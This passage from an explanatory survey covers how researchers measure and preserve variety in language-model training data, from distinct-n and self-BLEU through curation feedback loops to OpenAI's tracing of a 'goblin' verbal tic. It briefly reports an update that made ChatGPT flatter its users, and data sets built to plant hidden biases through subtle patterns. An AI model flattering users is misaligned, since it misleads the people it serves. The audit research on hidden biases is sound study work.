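Scores also fall as texts get longer. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, explains that the longer a document is, the less likely its next word is to be new. A writer who uses 5,000 different words could score 1 on a text of 1,000 words, but never more than 0.05 on a text of 100,000. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) therefore warns against comparing scores for texts of different lengths. A team can cut every text to the length of the shortest, but may then have to recalculate all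 its old scores whenever it adds a source. The paper favours the compression ratio, which is a file's size divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses better, so its ratio is higher, but the ratio also depends on length.

Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Here the references are the other texts in the same set:

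self-BLEU = the average, over all texts, of BLEU(text, all the others).

In the example above, two of the three word pairs in each sentence also occur in the other. A high score means the texts share a lot of wording. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that the calculation time grows with the square of the number of texts, and a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. Teams with large collections have to use a sample.

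Both measures miss ideas repeated in different words. "Mia's dog vanished", "Tom cannot find his rabbit" and "A parrot escapes from Grandma's kitchen" share no words, so their distinct-1 score is 1, the highest possible, even though all three are stories about lost pets.

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the start of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions, and had it write 100 endings. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's endings, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery is a landmark in 16. A phrase count could detect the bakery, but not that the policeman keeps being helpful, because the model expresses this in many ways.

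Xu and colleagues designed a measure for repeated plot elements. They cut a story off at various points, use a model to write many alternative continuations from each, and use GPT-4 to check whether a given plot element appears in them. An element that appears in a share p of the continuations scores −ln p, so one found in half of them scores 0.69 and one found in 1% scores 4.6. The final score is an average over the cut-off points, weighted towards the early ones, where the model has seen less of the story. The scores agreed moderately well with how surprising people found each passage. But the method requires many continuations and relies on a model to identify matching events.

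### How entropy can rise when content disappears

If someone has already sorted the items into kinds, entropy measures how evenly the items are spread across them:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each kind. Ten equally common plots give 3.32 bits, and a single plot gives 0. Suppose an old collection has ten plots, with lost pets at 60% and the other nine sharing the rest equally. A new collection has only six of these plots, all equally common.

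| | Old collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plots | 10 | 6 |
| Entropy | 2.24 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Effective number of plots (1 divided by the sum of squared shares) | 2.6 | 6.0 |

Entropy has risen even though four plots have disappeared, because the remaining six are more evenly spread. Someone who reads a few stories will find the new collection more varied, but anyone looking for one of the missing plots will find nothing. A team needs to report more than one number to show both changes.

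*Richness Is Not Evenness* found the same pattern in text from models trained repeatedly on model output. Between the starting generation and the ninth, the entropy that depends only on the number of different items fell by 0.81 bits, which means about 43% of them disappeared. The entropy based on the sum of the items' squared shares rose by 0.94 bits, which nearly doubles the effective number of items. Both changes occurred in all five repetitions of the experiment.

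On the same texts, distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU moved by less than 0.024, and none moved in the same direction in all five repetitions. When the texts were cut into 50-token blocks instead of at line breaks, self-BLEU fell every time, which would normally mean more variety. A team that tracked only these scores would have missed the loss.

### Comparing shares with a reference sample

Software can count words without help, but someone has to decide which plots to distinguish before it can count plots. A set of lost-pet stories will look varied if a team sorts it by animal, into dogs, cats, rabbits and parrots, but the stories all fall into one category if the team sorts by plot. Even when software groups similar texts, someone still has to choose what counts as similar and how fine the groups should be.

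Once the categories exist, the comparison is simple. The team works out each category's share in the new set and in the reference sample, and asks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, each set needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items. The table assumes random samples and two minutes of reading per item.

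| Fall in a category's share | Items needed in each set | Hours to read both sets |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | about 430 | 29 |
| From 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 154 |
| From 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 | 3,100 |

In each row, a category has lost half its share, but the rarer the category, the more stories someone has to read to notice the drop. A small team could check a common plot by hand, but for hairless cats, at one story in 1,000, it would need software to sort the stories.

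Sorting errors increase the number of stories needed. Suppose a model correctly labels every story in a category that makes up 2% of the set, but also puts 2% of all other stories there. A fall from 2% to 1% then looks like a fall from about 4% to 3%, and the team needs roughly 5,500 stories in each set instead of 2,300 to detect it. Testing many categories also makes false alarms more likely. If a team compares 20 unchanged categories at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of stories needed in each set from 2,300 to about 4,400.

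The main weakness of category shares is that they reveal changes only in features somebody thought to categorize. For example, if a team sorts its stories only by plot, the shares will not show that every hero is now called Tom.

### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that Doshi and Hauser used to compare stories, seem to avoid the need for categories. Software can compare two of them by their cosine similarity:

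similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

For the short lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), this gives 0.8. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The average similarity of all pairs measures how alike a set of texts is. But an average of 0.8 can't be interpreted without something to compare it with, and this problem became central to a dispute about whether language models all give the same answers.

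The claim comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 models and describes 25 in detail. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a motto about success and wealth. For 79% of model-request pairs, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. In one case, two models from the same company wrote the same motto word for word.

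Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reported that the 1,250 answers from 25 models formed just two clusters on a map of the embeddings. Answers in the larger cluster described time as a river, and those in the smaller one described it as a weaver. A sampling method meant to increase variety still left most pairs of answers very similar, so they concluded that developers need to address the problem in training.

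A re-evaluation published in September 2026 challenged the description, the comparison and the conclusion. The critics asked 15 newer models for metaphors on 12 subjects, 50 times each. Time was among the least diverse subjects and ranked last for variety within a single model's answers, so it was an unusually favourable example for the original claim.

The critics also obtained 2,150 of the original team's answers about time, from 43 models, and had a language model list what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of them, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving, supposedly the second cluster, in 3.3%. Dozens of other comparisons also appeared. The answers were therefore about as concentrated as the original paper suggested, but they didn't form two groups. The original map showed two clusters partly because it flattened the embeddings to two dimensions, which kept only 25% to 41% of the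 variation in the critics' own data.

The objection about the comparison matters more for anyone who uses embeddings. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of randomly paired answers, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of those pairs answer different requests, such as one about an iPhone case and one about time, and any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. The critics looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.

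Some of the original finding holds under this stricter comparison. In the test with the variety-increasing sampling method, 61% of the original pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The newer models the critics tested also had an average similarity of 0.805 across the 12 subjects, so the repetition has not gone away. It is uncertain how much of it is a fault, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and neither team had a reference sample of human answers. The critics tried to collect one from crowd workers but suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

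The case for changing training is weaker. When the critics asked the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one embedding measure of variety more than tripled. But when a language model sorted the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could explain. The most common idea did make up a smaller share of the answers, so rewording the request probably helped a little. The embedding measure greatly exaggerated the improvement, perhaps because it also responded to more varied wording.

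### A census of single words

When answers are one word long, a program can check whether they match without using embeddings or a judge. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of answers.

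For 20 of the categories, Parikh also compared the models' answers with those of American students, who had listed examples of each category in an older study. He used the first example each student wrote down. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of students, but the models named it only three times in 828 answers.

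The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were the clearest exception, because 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. People elsewhere would presumably have named other countries. The students' answers date from around 2004 and come from a narrow group, so comparison with a broader population would probably make the models look even more uniform. The procedures also differed, because the students wrote lists and the models gave one word.

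The census results also depend on how each category is worded. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, diamond got 30% of the answers, with sapphire and ruby close behind. When he asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone", as the students' instructions had put it, diamond got 88%. A team that rewords its prompt between two measurements could therefore see a large change in variety that has nothing to do with the models. When he asked for an unusual fruit instead of just a fruit, the 44 models named 12 different fruits rather than four, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

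These results are much easier to interpret than an average similarity, because anyone can check whether two models both said "oak". But they cover only single words, so they don't show whether the models would write ten stories with the same plot.

Parikh then looked for the training stage at which the answers become so uniform, using models whose developers have published a version from each stage. In three such series, the largest shift towards the common answers came with training on demonstrations, before any preference ratings. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) also found strong similarity after that stage. Both papers suggest that the demonstrations mostly bring out preferences the model already has. In Parikh's tests, versions trained to predict text but not yet trained on demonstrations already ranked the most common answer first among the leading candidates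 in 56% to 68% of categories.

One of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts before it was trained on demonstrations, but produced it 14% of the time afterwards. Parikh searched the 2.15 million demonstrations and found the word in only 395. In some of those, an imitation random-word tool returned it more often than any other word. This may have contributed to the increase, but Parikh presents it only as a correlation. The search took little effort because he already knew which word to look for.

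### An agent that searches a corpus for faults

A search is harder when nobody knows what the fault looks like. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave this task to an agent, a language model that can use tools and choose its next step. The agent searched the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web collection that covers more than 1,000 languages with one set of cleaning rules.

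The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, could freely count and group documents by website, date, language score and similar details, but it could read at most 300 documents per run. It was told to look for systematic faults but not which ones. Each finding had to include a description and a rule that selected the affected documents, so that software could count them exactly. The agent also had to estimate how many of the selected documents were really faulty, and a person then checked the estimate.

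Three runs, costing $2.21 to $2.84 each, produced seven different findings. The largest was a content farm on two free hosting domains, whose 1.4 million machine-generated documents supplied 12% of the words in the collection. In the first run, the agent counted the pages on these domains, sampled some, tested its rule and saved the finding after reading 162 documents.

To check the findings, Šuppa and colleagues mixed documents from each finding with randomly chosen documents and documents selected by other methods. One native speaker labelled 255 of them without seeing their web addresses or knowing why each was included. A document counted as defective if it was not in Slovak, mixed Slovak with another language, or was junk. A rule's precision is the share of the documents it selects that are defective.

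| What the rule selected | Share of the corpus | Documents labelled | Precision (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free hosting | 5.32% | 19 | 74% (51% to 88%) |
| Adult spam, jumbled words | 0.39% | 19 | 84% (62% to 94%) |
| Adult spam, keyword pages | 0.36% | 12 | 83% (55% to 95%) |
| Suspected machine translations | 0.28% | 14 | 7% (1% to 31%) |
| Adult spam, pages leading to other sites | 0.20% | 20 | 100% (84% to 100%) |
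| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 21 | 81% (60% to 92%) |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% (31% to 74%) |

Among 25 random documents, 8% were defective, so the labels clearly support most of the findings. They give less support for deleting everything on the two hosting domains, because about a quarter of the deleted pages, or some 370,000, would not be defective by this standard. That estimate is based on only 19 labels, so the true number could be anywhere from about 170,000 to 690,000.

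The documents suspected of being machine translations looked no worse than random documents, so the labels did not support the suspicion. This shows why a person should check an agent's claims, but it doesn't prove the agent wrong. The native speaker was looking for junk and text in the wrong language, and a fluent translation is neither. Twelve of the 14 labels also date from before the team clarified that a fluent page counts as junk if it exists only to place links or keywords. The native speaker later reviewed these labels and kept them.

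Precision doesn't measure how many defective documents the rules missed. The Czech rules, for instance, could be precise and still leave most of the Czech text in place. Also, only one Slovak speaker read the documents, so nobody knows how often another would have disagreed, especially about texts that mix two closely related languages.

A simpler method was better than the agent at finding faults. Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model the openings of 300 documents at once, with no tools. When they chose documents whose language the original software had been unsure about, the model produced four rules that the labels supported, for $1.03. No agent run produced more than three. Even a random sample of 300 documents contains about 16 pages from the content farm, so a person reading the sample would almost certainly have come across the farm too. But reading individual pages would not have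 shown that the farm made up 39% of one crawl from 2023 and almost none of the crawls before 2022. The agent's rules can also be run on the whole corpus in less than a second, because they use details that earlier processing had already recorded. Having the model classify every document would cost at least $12,000.

### Searching for what the data would teach

A model can learn something unwanted from a data set with no defective documents, as with the number lists that passed on a favourite animal. A rule that selects bad documents doesn't help, because the effect comes from a pattern across many examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) asks models to read a set of requests and answers as a whole and predict what training on it would change. The models are warned that some sets cause a hidden bias or habit and that others cause nothing notable.

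A separate model with access to the trained model's behavior then scores the prediction. This is a better test than asking whether an explanation sounds convincing, since anyone who looks at a large data set for long enough can find a suspicious pattern. The harmless sets are just as important, because without them an auditor who flagged every set would seem to have perfect sensitivity. A team could test its human reviewers the same way, but it would have to train a model on each set to learn the right answer.

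### Dividing the work between people and software

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether its new children's stories have a narrower range of plots than its old ones. Editors could read several sets of ten stories from each collection and list the plots they find, plus an "other" category. A list made from the new stories alone would omit any plot that has already disappeared. A language model can then sort 2,300 stories from each collection by plot. To measure how often it is wrong, the editors can sort a few hundred of the same stories without seeing its labels.

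Software can now calculate the shares and retrieve the stories behind any change. Suppose the share of fossil stories has fallen from 2% to 1%. The editors may find that the old collection contained many copies of the same fossil story and that the publisher has since removed the duplicates, so nothing of value was lost. Or they may find that the old stories had many different authors and that a model wrote most of the new ones. The share falls by the same amount in both cases, so the editors have to read the stories to tell which change occurred.

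They should also read the stories under "other". If that category has grown from 5% to 15%, the new collection may contain plots that nobody had listed, and the software will have counted them all as one category.

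## When the reviewers' choices themselves narrow the data

The editors may also have removed the fossil stories themselves. Curation means keeping some candidate data for training and discarding the rest. If editors always keep the better of two stories and like pets slightly more than fossils, the collection gradually loses its fossil stories, even though each choice may be sensible.

### How a mild preference adds up

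Suppose a model writes comic and sad stories equally often and equally well. A team shows reviewers random pairs of these stories and trains the next model on the one they prefer from each pair. When a pair has one story of each kind, reviewers prefer the comic one 60% of the time.

If comic stories have a share p, both stories in a pair are comic with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The share of comic stories among the winners is therefore

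p' = p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

If the next model copies the winners exactly, p' is also the share of comic stories that it writes. Repeating the process gives:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic stories | 50% | 55% | 60% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

The share of comic stories never rises by more than five percentage points in a round. Once sad stories are rare, they lose about a fifth of their remaining share each round. A weaker preference narrows the data more slowly. If comic stories won only 51% of mixed pairs, their share would reach 55% after ten rounds and take more than 100 rounds to reach 89%.

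### Why the average improves while variety disappears

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved a general version of this result. One of its examples is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users choose one to enlarge, and the JourneyDB data set contains only pictures that users enlarged.

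In their model, a person chooses from K outputs drawn at random from the current model. Each output x has a reward r(x), a number that represents how much people like it. The chance of choosing output k is

e^r(xₖ) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)).

In the story example, e^r is 1.5 for comic stories and 1 for sad ones, which gives a comic story a 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.6 chance of being chosen over a sad one. The next model then learns the distribution of the chosen outputs, and the process repeats. Choosing from more outputs strengthens the effect. After one round, comic stories make up 55% of the total if reviewers choose from two stories, 57.5% if they choose from four, and almost 60% if they choose from a very large number.

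Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r).

The average reward rises fastest when the outputs differ most in reward, because choosing between them then makes the most difference. But the average can't exceed the highest possible reward, so its increases must shrink towards zero, and the variance must shrink with them. Over ten rounds of the story example, the average rises from 1.25 to 1.45 and the variance falls from 0.063 to 0.024. A team that tracked only the average would see steady progress and miss the fall in variance.

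In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. If comic and sad stories had exactly the same reward, both would stay at 50%, but with any lasting difference, the kind with the lower reward would eventually disappear.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. In each round, their generator produced 50,000 pictures, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the chooser favoured pictures that a classifier rated as likely to show an aeroplane, the output became almost all aeroplanes within ten rounds. When it instead favoured pictures the classifier was confident about, whatever the class, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. The experiment involved no people, but human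 reviewers could have a similar effect if they find some subjects easier to judge.

### What changes when real data are mixed in

Suppose a share w of each round's training data consists of real stories, half of them comic. The formula becomes

p' = 0.5w + (1 − w) × [p + 0.2p(1 − p)],

and the share of comic stories settles at a level that depends on w.

| Real stories in each round | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
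|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic stories in the long run | 100% | 98% | 79% | 64% | 55% |

Real data therefore stop the sad stories from disappearing, but do not restore the original balance. The general theorems similarly show that the average of e^r stays above its starting value, so the output remains tilted towards what people prefer. They also show that the output stays within a fixed distance of the real data, provided that curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data (half if reviewers choose from pairs, a quarter if they choose from four). This condition is stricter than necessary in the story example, where even 10% real data is enough to keep both kinds of story.

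When a third of the data in the CIFAR-10 experiment was curated and the rest was real, the ten classes stayed about equally common. The average reward still rose before levelling off.

### How actual pipelines depart from the theorem

The proof that only the top outputs survive assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the first model produces some outputs at that limit. It also makes several assumptions that seldom hold in practice:

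- All choosers share one fixed preference. Real raters disagree, and their guidelines change. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, show that the average reward may not reach its maximum if some people's preferences run against everyone else's.
- Each model trains only on the latest winners. Developers usually keep older data, which slows or stops the loss.
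- The model copies the winners perfectly. With a finite sample, rare content can also vanish by chance, like the hairless cat.
- All outputs compete with one another. Raters of a language model usually compare answers to the same request, so a model could keep writing sad stories for users who ask for them and still write only comic ones for users who just ask for a story.

The data can narrow sharply without many rounds of choosing. Developers commonly train a model to maximise predicted preference minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of choosing from a very large number of outputs have the same result as one such training run with β = 1/t. If β is 0.1, a single fully optimised run would raise the share of comic stories from 50% to 98%.

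### The case for selection

Selection can also prevent model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues (numbers that describe a matrix) to within 1%. Its usual answer was right for 20% of problems. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was right for 60% of problems, but the one it rated most probable was right for only 19%, so it needed outside help to identify the good answers.

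A new model trained on ten million unfiltered answers did worse than the model that produced them. When software kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

The paper also gives a threshold for how good a verifier, the person or program that accepts or rejects examples, has to be. Let φ be the chance that it keeps a correctly labelled example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrongly labelled one. For sorting items into two classes, training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before selection is below

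1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

A reviewer with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity keeps 30% of wrong labels and 98% of correct ones, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones after selection if fewer than 77% of the labels were wrong before review. The theorem assumes unlimited data and independent decisions about each example, so a real team would need to stay well below that threshold.

A test on news summaries shows that choosing a verifier can be difficult. Feng and colleagues had a Llama 2 model write summaries, then kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with professional summaries of the same articles. A model trained on this selection did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. But when a Llama 3 model made the selection, the trained model did only about as well as one trained on a random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. The successful selection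 relied on professional summaries, which a team seldom has for the data it wants to check.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, ask how long such gains last. They analyse linear regression with a verifier that has a central belief about the right answer and accepts examples close enough to it. Rejecting the others reduces random error but introduces the verifier's bias. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier's belief is at most

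ρ²ᵏ × (the distance at the start) + sampling noise,

where ρ is less than 1. The noise disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, so the model ends up with the verifier's belief. A stricter verifier only gets it there sooner.

For example, say the right value is 10, the first model estimates 8, and the verifier believes it is 11. The estimate improves as it rises towards 10, then gets worse as it approaches 11. A team that stopped measuring after the early rounds would see only the improvement.

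The experiments mostly show gains followed by a plateau. In one experiment, a model trained on 500 handwritten digits went through 40 rounds of selection and retraining. Its best score for distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real digits. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

### Why both results can be true

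Ferbach and Feng reach opposite-sounding conclusions because correctness and variety are different goals. Discarding wrong answers to an arithmetic problem removes only variety that nobody wants. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and overlap with professional summaries, so their results do not show whether the selected data covered fewer topics or styles.

Ferbach's theorem predicts that a perfect correctness check would not reduce the variety of correct answers. If every correct answer has the same reward and every wrong answer a lower one, all the correct answers survive in their original proportions to one another. The theorem does not account for answers lost by chance in sampling, but those losses occur without selection too.

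A check's mistakes can narrow the data if they affect some kinds of example more than others. Suppose a reviewer passes 98% of good stories in standard English but only 90% of equally good stories in dialect, because some dialect words look like errors. Each round of selection and retraining then multiplies the ratio of standard to dialect stories by 0.98/0.90. After ten rounds, dialect stories fall from half of the data to 30%, even though the reviewer never intended to prefer standard English. Yi and colleagues found a similar problem in their digit experiment, where the verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were harder for the model to generate.

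Selection can also improve an average while leaving out material that matters for difficult cases. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) compares published results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The model averaged 56.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and 53.3% after training on the full set of 59,000 from which they came. On the hardest questions, however, scores in other experiments rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. The examples came from different collections, so their number may not explain the whole difference. One explanation, from the paper's theory, is that a small set of hard examples helps most when data are plentiful and the model is already good at the task.

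### Whether raters favour familiar text

The theorem covers what happens if people share a preference, but not what that preference is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The team measured familiarity by the probability that a language model without preference training gave to each answer.

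They then fitted

reward = true quality + α × log(probability) + noise.

If α is zero, familiarity makes no difference. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one Llama model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with a GLM model, so more familiar answers clearly received higher helpfulness ratings.

Preference training amplifies such a tendency. By the team's derivation, when several answers are equally good, the trained model gives each a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power

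γ = 1 + α/β,

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose lost-pet stories start at 20%, nine other plots share the rest equally, and γ is 3. Lost-pet stories then rise to 56%, even though all ten plots are equally good. The value of 3 is only an illustration. The estimates of α use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't simply be inserted into it.

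*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Familiarity could explain some of those choices, but so could small differences in quality that a five-point scale misses.

The same objection applies to the estimate of α. Zhang and colleagues matched the HelpSteer pairs on correctness, but a familiar answer may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to call it more helpful. The correlation is strong evidence that raters favour familiar text, but weaker evidence that they favour it because it is familiar.

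It is also doubtful that this tendency causes most of the narrowing in current models. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two series of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories after each stage of training, then measured how predictable the stories were to an outside model. Training on demonstrations made the stories 9.2% less surprising in one series and 24.9% in the other. After preference training, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%, so by this measure preference training caused no further narrowing. The stories did become more predictable to each series' own final model after preference training, but this may be partly because models can easily predict their own writing.

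Parikh's one-word tests likewise showed the largest shift during training on demonstrations. People may have chosen those demonstrations partly because they looked familiar, in which case the same tendency would have taken effect at an earlier stage. But demonstrations do not always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can be too similar or too varied compared with the target, depending on the model and data, and that further training can correct either problem.

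Replacing human raters with models would not clearly help. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that models favoured answers from their own family, and that this preference shrank by 61% after adjusting for the probability the judge assigned to each answer. In their story experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini detected no increase in model judges' preference for predictable writing as training progressed. But when asked which text was "more creative", one judge chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

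### Using reviewers who disagree

Conflicting preferences might prevent the narrowing that a single preference can cause. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a process in which one preference decides a share q of the choices and an opposing preference decides the rest. If the two favour clearly different outputs, both kinds of output can survive without any real data, in shares close to q and 1 − q.

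More precisely, the share of the first kind eventually stays between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂), where κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much each group's preference also rewards the other group's favourites. If the groups want very different things, κ₁ and κ₂ are close to zero and both limits are close to q. The process then preserves both groups' favourites, but outputs that neither group favours still disappear.

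This result depends on reviewers choosing from many outputs. Suppose 60% of reviewers always choose a comic story if they can, and 40% always choose a sad one. If they see only two stories at a time, comic stories win 60% of the comparisons between a comic story and a sad one, as in the first example, so they again reach 89% after ten rounds and eventually take over. With more stories to choose from, the 40% can usually find a sad one.

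| Stories each reviewer chooses from | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic stories in the long run | 100% | 80% | 68% | 60% |

A team that collects preferences in pairs therefore can't protect a minority taste just by recruiting reviewers who hold it.

Falahati and colleagues found in their own CIFAR-10 experiment that an even split between two preferences left an effective number of about three classes out of ten, calculated from entropy. With a 40:60 split the number fell to 2.2, and with 30:70 it was barely above one. Five equally weighted preferences left 5.4. The method worked best when the groups were equal and offered little protection to a minority of 30%. In a text experiment with GPT-2, conflicting preferences kept answer lengths more varied when the two target lengths were further apart. The researchers measured only length, so the result does not show whether the method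 would preserve variety in plots or opinions.

### Quotas and fresh human data

A quota is the most direct way to protect a known category. The team compares comic stories only with other comic stories, and sad stories only with other sad ones, then keeps a fixed number of each. In their digit experiment, Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images for each digit so that the easy digits would not crowd out the rest.

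The quota protects only the categories on the list. All the sad stories could still have the same plot, and the verifier in the digit experiment was biased against some images despite the quota. A quota can also force a team to keep poor examples from a category where the model is weak. The team could instead set a minimum quality and ask people to write more stories for any category that falls short.

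*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another approach, DivPO, which rewards rarity directly by keeping rare answers if their quality is high. This avoids fixed categories, but the team still has to decide what counts as rare. A measure based on wording could favour a lost-pet story just because it is told in unusual words.

Teams can also try to get more varied candidates before reviewers choose. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one, and report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the possible answers. Whichever prompt a team uses, reviewers who keep choosing the most familiar answer will discard much of the added variety.

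Fresh human data help for a different reason, because they add material that reviewers have not already selected. A token amount is probably not enough. In the table of real stories above, 98% of the output still ends up comic when 1% of the stories are real. The new data also have to be independent. Writers who consult a chatbot may bring back the same common ideas, and editors will tilt the real data too if they select human stories by the same taste.

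### Keeping minority judgments

Teams often discard disagreement before training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons from which its makers removed outlying judgments and high-disagreement cases. They credit this filtering, along with careful recruitment and quality control, for a weighted kappa of 0.89. Filtering makes sense if the outliers are mistakes, but it also removes evidence of real differences in taste.

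Majority voting can speed up the narrowing. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of preferring the comic story and five vote independently, the comic story wins 68% of mixed pairs. Its share then reaches 88% after five rounds, compared with 89% after ten rounds without majority voting. If the team keeps only unanimous verdicts, the comic story wins 88% of the mixed pairs that remain.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead treats the label as the share of people who prefer each answer. If 60% prefer the comic story, a team could give it 60% of the training weight and the sad one 40%. The team needs several judgments per pair to estimate that share. If the true share is p, the standard error with m independent judgments is √(p(1 − p)/m). For a 60% share, that is about 22 percentage points with five people and five points with 100.

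Keeping the 40% avoids the extra narrowing from majority voting, but the data still narrows. On average, the next model still follows the original formula, and comic stories reach 89% after ten rounds. The team would also need quotas, real data or larger sets of candidates to preserve the sad stories.

It can at least detect the tilt before training anything by recording the style of both stories in each comparison. About 200 pairs of mixed style give it an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50%. The editors then have to decide whether the comic stories are better or just more to their taste.

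## Tracing a complaint back to the training data

A team that never checks its reviewers' choices for bias may discover it only after training, when users complain about the model. These complaints are usually vague, so the team has to work out what changed in the model's answers, and then which data or rewards caused the change. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases, one about its models' increasing use of the word "goblin" and the other about an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users.

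### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company responded by checking for verbal tics, expressions that a model keeps repeating whether or not they suit the context. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

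Many of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples from users, including an answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming at first. The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and the company looked at which users were seeing them. Many had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Selecting it added an instruction for the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor.

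| | Nerdy responses | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT responses | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of "goblin" mentions | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Mentions per response (overall average = 1) | 26.7 | 0.34 |

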